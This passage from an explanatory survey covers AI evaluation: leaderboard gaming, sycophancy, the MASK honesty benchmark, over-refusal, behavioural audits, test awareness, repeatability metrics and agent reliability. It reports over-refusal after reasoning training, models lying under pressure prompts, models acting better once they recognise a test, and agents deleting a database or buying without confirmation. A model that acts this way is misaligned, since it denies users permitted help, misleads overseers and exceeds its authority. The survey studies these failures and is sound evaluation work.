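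The two sides also disagree about how much private testing can raise a model's rating. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate if the gain comes from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would on average score about 14 points too high.

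Real variants differ, however, so a developer can also gain by choosing the one whose style best suits Arena's voters. LMArena regards this as a real improvement and says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues regard it as overfitting, getting better at a test without getting better at the work it represents. They disagree partly about whether pleasing these voters is the same as being a better model.

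Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions resembling those on Arena, but LMArena points out that a model grades the answers instead of people. The experiment therefore shows that developers can train for this kind of question, but not how many rating points they would gain from human voters. Singh and colleagues also estimate that access to the data was uneven, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights shared less than a third.

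Meta's entry shows that a rating can mislead even when luck plays no part. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operators acknowledged that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized for human preference and should have made that clearer. They then added the downloadable version. Willison also criticized the operators' response to Singh and colleagues for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of variants and keep the best one.

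According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants, but a pre-release score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove any gain from luck, but developers still gain from choosing the variant voters like best.

### Approval by agreeing

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Preference votes can reward it, because a voter who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that confirms it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that people in small trials had liked the update.

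The same risk applies to systems that carry out tasks. Arena's leaderboard for agents includes users' approval of the finished task and a comparison of praise with complaints. These measures help show whether an agent did what the user wanted, but a user may praise a report whose errors are found a month later.

To measure sycophancy, an evaluator can put a false claim in the prompt and check whether the model corrects it. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) asked models to help plan a drone flight across a flat Earth to the "ice wall" of Antarctica. On a scale where 1 means complete resistance to false premises, nine large models ranged from 0.25 for Grok-4 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. The same models had similar, often perfect, scores for abstract reasoning. Pei and colleagues conclude that resistance to false premises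 depends more on how developers train a model than on its ability.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The study used 21 prompts, and only some concerned sycophancy, so one or two responses could account for most of a model's score. Claude Opus 4.1 graded every response, including its own. An AI system also designed the experiment and drafted the paper under human guidance, as the conference required.

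A test made up only of false premises has another weakness, because a model that contradicted every user would get full marks. If a model gives 112 as the answer to 17 × 6 and the user correctly replies that it is 102, the model should change its answer. An evaluator needs to include both true and false corrections to tell whether a model is learning from the user or just giving in.

### From truthful answers to honest ones

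For years, the best-known test in this area was TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse because they had learned popular myths more thoroughly.

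Developers often cite such results as evidence of honesty, but Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that these tests mostly measure accuracy. A model that never learned the truth about knuckle cracking is not lying when it repeats the myth, and teaching it the fact will raise its score without making it more honest. This is consistent with later TruthfulQA results, in which still larger models scored higher, reversing the original trend.

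MASK tries to separate the two by checking what the model says when it has no reason to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%) was above 5%. The evaluator sends a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. The evaluator also asks about the proposition three times in neutral terms and, if the answers agree, treats them as the model's belief. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions provide a further check.

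A language model then extracts the position each response takes on the proposition. A program compares these positions and counts a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, whether or not the belief is true.

| Belief: was the rate above 5%? | Statement under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Is the statement honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
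| No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

In the third row, the model wrongly believes the rate was below 5% and still says so under pressure. This is a sincere error, which misinforms the reader but is not a lie. In the last row, the model's statement is true, but MASK counts it as a lie because it contradicts the model's own belief. A benchmark that checked only the final statement against the facts would fail the response in the third row and pass the one in the last.

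*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Others ask it to invent statistics, defend a falsehood it has already stated, continue a draft that contains one, or write disinformation. The last kind gives the model a reason to misstate a widely known fact.

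Of the ten leading models in Ren and colleagues' main comparison, all from early 2025 or before, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. With 1,500 examples, the difference between Llama and Claude is too small to show which lies more often.

A model can rarely lie on MASK without usually telling the truth, because the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, which counts evading a question the same as answering it honestly. None of the models was openly honest in more than 46% of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded the question, refused, or shown no consistent belief in at least 27% of them.

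Ren and colleagues also found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). This supports measuring the two separately. It doesn't establish that larger models are more inclined to deceive, because many of the pressure prompts are instructions, which larger models may simply be better at following. In MASK, being helpful to one person conflicts with being honest to another, much as in the landlord's request.

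The scoring assumes an intent to deceive without testing for it, and some people will object that a model playing a company spokesman isn't lying. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious role-play and chose situations in which the output could plausibly mislead a real audience. The scoring also ignores lies of omission, so a model could leave out a failed inspection and still pass. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 examples, which is accurate enough to distinguish Grok 2 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not to rank models a few points apart.

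### Refusing too little and too much

Harmlessness is an even broader category than honesty. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests of toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and fairness, and truthfulness. Some of these tests depend on flawed automatic detectors. The survey describes research in which toxicity detectors relied too much on mentions of minority groups, so they flagged harmless sentences about those groups and missed hateful ones that used polite language. Detectors trained on older collections of harmful content also did badly on real conversations with chatbots.

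In a refusal test, the evaluator sends a model a list of harmful requests, often disguised to get past its safeguards, and reports the attack success rate, the share that obtain a harmful response. Someone has to decide which responses count as harmful. Searching for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" misses harmful responses in which the model apologizes and then gives the instructions anyway. It also counts a response as harmful if the model agrees to help but writes nonsense.

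A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this test, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. XSTest, a benchmark introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 prompts that a model should refuse.

As with false alarms about hints, wrongful refusals can far outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that wrongly refuses 2% of the rest will refuse about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. A developer might accept that for questions about nerve agents, where one harmful answer could be catastrophic, but not for questions about cleaning products.

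### Does a higher safety score mean a safer model?

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable in general. In a 2024 paper, Ren and other researchers compared models' scores on many safety benchmarks with an overall measure of capability derived from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked overall capability. The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

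Patients are better off if a model stops giving dangerous medical advice because it has learned more medicine, so the correlation isn't a fault in itself. But it is a mistake to credit the improvement to safety work, or to expect it to continue when knowledge doesn't help, such as when the model is pressured to lie.

If all safety scores rose with capability, training a model to reason better should also improve its conduct. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* by comparing ordinary chat models with reasoning models made from them. They studied three conversion methods: supervised fine-tuning on examples of written reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger reasoning model.

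| Measure | Original chat models | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusal of ordinary ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers to those questions | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |

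All three methods greatly increased over-refusal on the ethics questions, which asked only whether an action was wrong. Fine-tuning also more than doubled the toxicity score, so the fine-tuned models refused more harmless questions while producing more offensive text. A single refusal rate would not have shown both changes. The two ethics figures for fine-tuning add up to more than 100%, so the scoring apparently counted some responses as both refusals and correct answers.

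Kini and colleagues gave the models personal details about several people, together with examples of refusing to disclose them, then asked for the details. The original models leaked them in 22.4% of cases and the fine-tuned ones in 82.7%, but the distilled ones did better than the originals, leaking them in only 5.1%. The paper's most dramatic chart shows a decline on all six of its measures, but no single method did that badly on all of them. The chart combines the fall in safety from distilled models, the rise in stereotyping from reinforcement learning and the loss of privacy from fine-tuning.

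Kini and colleagues suggest that developers watch how far training shifts a model's probabilities from those of the original, since larger shifts often accompanied worse conduct. But in their own figures, distillation shifted a small model about as far as reinforcement learning did on one set of prompts designed to elicit toxic text, although distilled models on average became only slightly more toxic. Measuring the shift may provide a useful warning, but it doesn't replace testing the model's conduct.

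The models had between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and companies with larger models may do more safety training after teaching them to reason. The results are therefore weak evidence of how today's leading systems behave. They do show that a model may not still behave safely after further training, even if its mathematics scores have improved.

### Whose values?

Evaluators must decide the correct answer to an ethics question before they can mark a model's response right or wrong, and they must also decide which requests a model should refuse. Growing cannabis at home is generally legal in Canada but a crime in Japan, so a model that treats questions about it the same way in both countries will be too strict in one or too lax in the other.

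Votes don't settle the matter, because the result depends on who votes. Arena's visitors choose to take part and aren't a representative sample of any population. If 60% of voters always preferred a blunt model to a gentle one, and the rest always preferred the gentle one, the blunt model would lead by about 70 points. That is twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November 2026, but the blunt model would still be the wrong choice for 40% of voters.

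In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. They found substantial mismatches, and models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. The models tested are old, and answering multiple-choice questions isn't the same as conversing, but the study shows that feedback from a limited group can move a model towards that group's views.

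One response is to use a common standard, at least for conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as helping someone to make a poison. Without one, a developer could excuse any failure as a difference in values. Critics reply that most requests don't involve such conduct, and that averaging many people's judgments imposes the majority's taste on everyone else. Each argument is sound for some kinds of request. Evaluators can reasonably use one answer key to test refusals on chemical weapons, but when they test advice on religion or family life, they need to report whose judgments they used and, ideally, give separate results for different groups.

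MASK avoids much of this dispute by using only verifiable facts and leaving out widely debated questions. Its users must still accept that honesty should take priority over an instruction to mislead, but that principle is easier to defend across cultures than a judgment about how blunt a chatbot should be.

### Behavioural audits

The tests above mostly examine one response at a time. A behavioural audit instead puts the model in a developing situation, often with simulated tools such as email, and records what it does. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models this way, using conflicting instructions and pressure that increased over several turns. Human raters judged the scenarios realistic. Model graders scored the responses, and their scores were checked against human labels. Even the best models had gaps in particular categories.

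The study also found that models that scored high in one category of alignment tended to score high in the others, as if alignment were a single quality. This is evidence against treating approval, honesty and harmlessness as entirely separate, and it suggests that a buyer can use an overall score to narrow down a list of models.

The aims of alignment can conflict within a single model even when scores for them correlate across models. Such a correlation shows that some models do better overall, possibly because a careful developer worked on every aim at once. In Kini and colleagues' experiment, distillation improved privacy but increased stereotyped responses. A hospital concerned about privacy therefore needs the privacy result as well as the average.

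Writing and staging such scenarios by hand is slow, so developers have begun to automate the work. Anthropic released one tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A person describes a situation in a few sentences, an auditor model simulates the user and any tool results, and another model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 of these descriptions.

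In some scenarios, models working for a fictional company tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as releasing clean water into the sea. They seemed to respond more to how the story was set up than to any danger. Audits like this are good at finding conduct to examine more closely. But the share of transcripts that contain such conduct isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use, because the auditor may press the model much harder than most users would, and the score depends on the grader.

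### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better during it, which makes the results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it treats 80% of audit runs as tests, the evaluator will see misconduct in 2.8% of runs (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). If it treats only 5% of situations in ordinary use as tests, the rate there will be about 9.6%. Running the audit on more scenarios of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but no closer to 9.6%.

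Models can often recognize tests when asked to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. This result doesn't show how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they behave differently as a result.

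Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The share in which it suspected a test could be higher, since models' written reasoning often omits factors that influenced their answers.

Evaluators try to make tests harder to recognize. Ren and colleagues avoided stock names such as "Alice" and "ABC Company" and prompts written by language models, since these can give a test away. *Pressure Reveals Character* used human raters to check realism, which helps but may not be enough, because a model could detect patterns that people miss. Comparing a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in a sample of real conversations is a better check, but usually only the developer has access to those conversations, and privacy limits how it can use them.

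Bad results are less vulnerable than good ones to the problem of models recognizing tests and behaving better in them. Suppose a company delays a release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If the model behaved better because it recognized those tests, its conduct in ordinary use would be even worse. The tests could still overstate the problem in some other way, for example by making it unusually tempting to exceed the limits. But delaying a release after a failed test requires weaker assumptions than going ahead after a clean result.

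## Repeatability of correct answers

A model that behaves well in one audit, or answers a question correctly once, may not do so the next time. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeatability means that a model answers correctly every time it is asked the same question or a close variant.

Repeatability requires correctness as well as consistency. Suppose an evaluator shows a model a photo of four coffee mugs and asks six times how many there are. A model that answers "5" every time is consistent but wrong. An evaluator who knows the answer will find this error in a single test, but a user who doesn't know it can't discover the error by asking again. Withholding an answer when two runs disagree, as Kalai and colleagues did with SimpleQA, wouldn't catch it either. If a model instead answers "4" five times and "5" once,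 a single test will probably miss the error, but a majority vote over several runs will usually correct it.

### Scoring repeated runs

Pass@1 is the chance that a model succeeds on one attempt, pass@k is the chance that it succeeds on at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 for testing agents. Pass@10 is the right measure for a programmer who can run ten candidate programs through a set of tests and keep one that works, while pass^k is the right measure for a company that acts on every answer without checking it.

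To estimate these chances, an evaluator runs a question n times, counts the c correct answers, and works out what a random selection of k of those runs would contain:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is zero when c is smaller than k. If five of six runs are correct, there are 15 ways to choose four of them. In five of these, all four runs are correct, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. All 15 include at least one correct run, so pass@4 is 1.

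| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler method of raising the share of correct runs to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For example, a model that is right half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two runs, it gets none right a quarter of the time, one right half the time and both right a quarter of the time. The simpler method scores these outcomes as 0, 0.25 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.375. The formula above scores them as 0, 0 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.25.

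A pass^k score means little without the value of k. If a model has an independent 98% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, its pass^4 is 0.92 and its pass^16 is 0.72.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that applies this stricter kind of score to easy questions. Its name contrasts with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question, or seed, and three close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order. Another asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

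The prompts cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, doing simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 prompts include an image and the other 228 are text only. Google DeepMind has published 112 prompts and kept 432 private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

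Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each model answered every prompt six times without web search or code. That makes 3,264 answers per model. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If an evaluator estimates this by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 scores, a family with one wrong answer among its 24 scores 0.33. Two wrong answers on different prompts reduce the score to 0.11.

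The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. But they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Faisal gives 80.5% for Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it could solve about 99% of families at least once, so family pass@4 barely distinguishes it from the best models.

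Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Rojas reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Even if all the other mistakes came from text-only prompts, the error rate on those prompts would be only about half the rate on prompts with images. A company that processes only text should therefore expect better results than the overall score suggests. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. If a model misreads which letter is third, for example, its further reasoning starts from the wrong letter.

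### Failures that cluster

If a model had an independent 98% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right 72% of the time. All five leading models did so more often, even though none was more than about 98% accurate. Their wrong answers must therefore cluster in particular prompts or families.

Faisal gives Astra's pass@1 as 97.8%, which implies about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264. If these had been scattered at random, Astra would have lost about 41 families. It lost the equivalent of about 10, or one for every seven wrong answers, so it was highly reliable on most families and repeatedly made mistakes on a few.

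When errors cluster, developers can look for the kinds of question that cause them and send those questions to a person or another program. But an average score can badly mislead someone whose work consists mainly of those questions. A warehouse that uses a model to count boxes in photographs needs to know how often the model miscounts boxes, however well it does on the other 19 skills. Asking again also helps less when the same prompt tends to fail every time.

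### How the questions were chosen

The low scores on Humanity's First Exam are partly due to how Kelly and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models made a mistake on it in four attempts. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. As with SimpleQA, the results therefore don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

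The filter could still keep questions that models almost always answer correctly. Each seed had 20 chances to produce a mistake, and one mistake was enough to pass, so a seed that every model answered correctly 95% of the time had about a 64% chance of passing (1 − 0.95²⁰). This makes the exam good at finding occasional failures, which a single-attempt filter would often miss.

Kelly and colleagues also required "Shock Value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. They started by collecting embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses that users notice, but miscopying an invoice number could do more damage than miscounting mugs, even though it looks less absurd.

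People don't always answer these questions correctly either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models scored higher, at 96% to 98%, but the comparison is rough because their figures also include the variants. A person answering the same four questions four times each would probably make occasional mistakes too. Without a human score for whole families, it's hard to say how far the models fall short of human reliability.

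Google sells some of the models it tested, and a Gemini model graded the answers. There is little sign that this helped Google, since an OpenAI model came first and most answers are too short to leave a grader much discretion. The question filtering may even have helped OpenAI slightly, because it used two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI. Small differences in rank deserve little weight because, with only 136 families, Astra's score has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points either way.

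### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Developers can make a model's answers vary less by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. The software divides the model's score for each possible next token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely. At zero, the software always takes that token. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

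Rounding is one reason a model can answer the same prompt differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A model's scores come from very long sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the chip divides up those sums. A model's scores for the same prompt can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

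When two tokens have nearly equal scores, such tiny differences can decide which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 responses were identical.

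Both descriptions of the birthplace are correct, but a similar split partway through a long calculation could lead to different answers. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so near ties have many more chances to occur. Customers of a commercial service may also get different answers because the company has updated the model or changed its hidden instructions.

Removing all of this variation would make testing easier, because an engineer could reproduce any failure exactly, but it wouldn't correct wrong answers. It would also guarantee the same answer only when the prompt is identical, and two people with the same question rarely type the same words.

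### Rewording the question

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. The rewording kept the original numbers and answers, unlike the altered mathematics problems described earlier. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and several small open ones.

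GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions. Faghih and colleagues discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. A model grader then checked that each new version called for exactly the same information as the original, and an entailment model checked that the two implied each other. To limit random variation, the researchers set the tested models to always choose the most likely next token.

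The table shows accuracy with the original wording, average accuracy across all wordings, and the share of questions with mixed results (answered correctly with some wordings and incorrectly with others).

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, average | GSM8K, mixed | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
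| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.2% | 16.4% | 56.6% | 55.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 16.5% | 65.2% | 61.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 34.0% | 28.8% | 29.6% | 36.4% |

Average accuracy hides much of the instability because gains and losses cancel out. GPT-4o's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by less than one point, yet more than a quarter of the questions had mixed results. In the most extreme case, Qwen-3 1.7B was equally accurate on TruthfulQA with the original wording and with a majority vote across all wordings, but the two results differed on 23.1% of questions.

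Some of the mixed results probably come from faulty rewording. People checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two versions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If a question had five new versions, each with a 5% chance of changing the meaning, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty version. Such errors could explain part of the drop on GSM8K, where average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for every model, strong or weak. The models may also have seen the original questions in training, which would produce a similar drop. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks by several judges left their conclusions unchanged, so faulty rewording is unlikely to explain all of the mixed results.

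The factual benchmarks mark declining to answer separately from answering wrongly, so a mixed result can mean that a model guessed wrongly with one wording and declined with another, rather than that a right answer became wrong. Qwen-3 1.7B had mixed results on 47% of SimpleQA questions but answered only about 1% correctly, so it must mostly have been switching between wrong answers and declining to answer. The mathematics results are a better guide to how often rewording affects correctness.

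Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more stable, though neither size nor reasoning removed the problem. Faghih and colleagues also had each model reword a question several times before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, six of the seven models tested gave more right answers this way. They see this as evidence that models contain more knowledge than they reliably retrieve. However, five of those six also gave many more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, its score would have fallen from about −30 to −56. GPT-4.1 was the exception, gaining 2.4 percentage points in right answers and only 0.2 in wrong ones.

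Answering one wording of a question correctly is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. Like pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording rises with the number of attempts, even if the model is guessing.

### The same question from different people

A model may also change its answer because of information about the person asking. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They repeated each request 100 times, each time adding a description of a different imaginary American, with details such as age, education and occupation. They then used a language model to turn each response into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which BERTScore uses to compare single tokens. The models' scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, and xAI's Grok-4 had the highest.

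Responses can differ even when the asker stays the same, so Banyas and colleagues also sent each request 100 times with a single description of the asker. Suppose a model scores 0.90 in that control test and 0.86 with 100 different askers. Only the gap of 0.04 can be due to who is asking. A researcher who looked only at the 0.86 would mistake mostly random variation for the model tailoring its facts to the asker. The same control would improve studies of rewording, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

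Banyas and colleagues measure whether a model gives people the same facts, and deliberately don't measure whether those facts are true. A model that gave all 100 people the same five false statements would get a perfect score. The method also penalizes harmless differences, because most topics have far more than five true facts worth mentioning. Telling a farmer and a nurse different things about climate change could be helpful, manipulative or neither, depending on which facts the model chose. Similarity scores can also miss a wrong number, as they can when used to check summaries.

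Banyas and colleagues use the average score, 0.86, as the standard for an acceptable model. Unless all models have the same score, some will fall below the average, and the average doesn't show how much consistency users need. To find out whether a chatbot gives some groups worse information, an evaluator could ask it questions with one right answer while varying the description of the asker, then compare accuracy between groups.

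### Answers that change from day to day

People who use chatbots for information usually get one answer on one day, so Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that none of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods surrounding the more sensitive questions. But some answers changed between days, relied on outdated figures, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

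*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study by TRT Haber, gives several examples and lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of the chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer throughout the ten weeks was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, so these changes were failures of repeatability.

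Other mistakes had different causes. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from 14,526, the total up to and including 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result included people who arrived on 1 August. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A chatbot that named Starmer every day would have been right at the start of July and wrong by September.

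With only 22 questions, the study can't estimate how often chatbots give unstable answers in general, and it doesn't isolate the cause of each change. An answer might change because the chatbot picks different words by chance, finds different web pages or runs on an updated model. The cause makes little difference to someone checking whether they need ID to vote, but a developer needs to know it to decide whether to change the search system, the model or its settings.

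Some changes in chatbots' answers from day to day are improvements. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims shortly before it published articles debunking them, then asked again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, Grok and one Gemini model first described an AI-generated image of Earth as real and later answered correctly, though in other cases chatbots kept repeating the false claim. An evaluator who runs the same questions every day therefore needs a dated answer key to credit chatbots for correcting themselves and mark them down for repeating answers that are no longer true.

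## Dependability of agents that act

A chatbot's error can mislead its user, but an agent can also act on an error before anyone checks its work, for example by cancelling the wrong flight. Evaluators therefore need to measure more than an agent's success rate. Dependability is the wider property that justifies relying on a system, and for an agent it includes repeatability, robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and limited harm.

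The concept of dependability comes from engineering. Avizienis and colleagues (2004) describe it as a combination of reliability, availability (being ready when needed), safety, integrity (freedom from improper changes) and maintainability. Reliability here means only the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why that probability is hard to calculate for agents. The calculation requires a clear definition of failure, a known range of tasks and fixed operating conditions. But an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it encounters web pages that no designer anticipated, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers instead measure several kinds of behaviour and call the result reliability, although it covers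 most of dependability. They leave out availability and maintainability, which depend mainly on the servers and software that run the agent.

An average success rate hides most of these differences. Suppose two agents that manage files each complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails by putting a document in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting documents from a shared drive. Harmful failures do happen. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

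### τ-bench and repeated runs

Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024 to test agents on customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and must follow written policies on matters such as refunds. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct version, so an agent that gives the wrong refund fails the task even if it was polite.

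The same request can come from thousands of customers, so Yao and colleagues ran each task several times and reported pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its chance of completing a retail task on all eight attempts was below 25%.

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, on which agents were considerably more accurate. A wrong answer key can make a good agent look overconfident by marking an answer the agent is sure of as wrong. It can also make an agent look consistent by marking the same answer wrong on every run. This may be why removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' calibration but didn't reliably improve their consistency.

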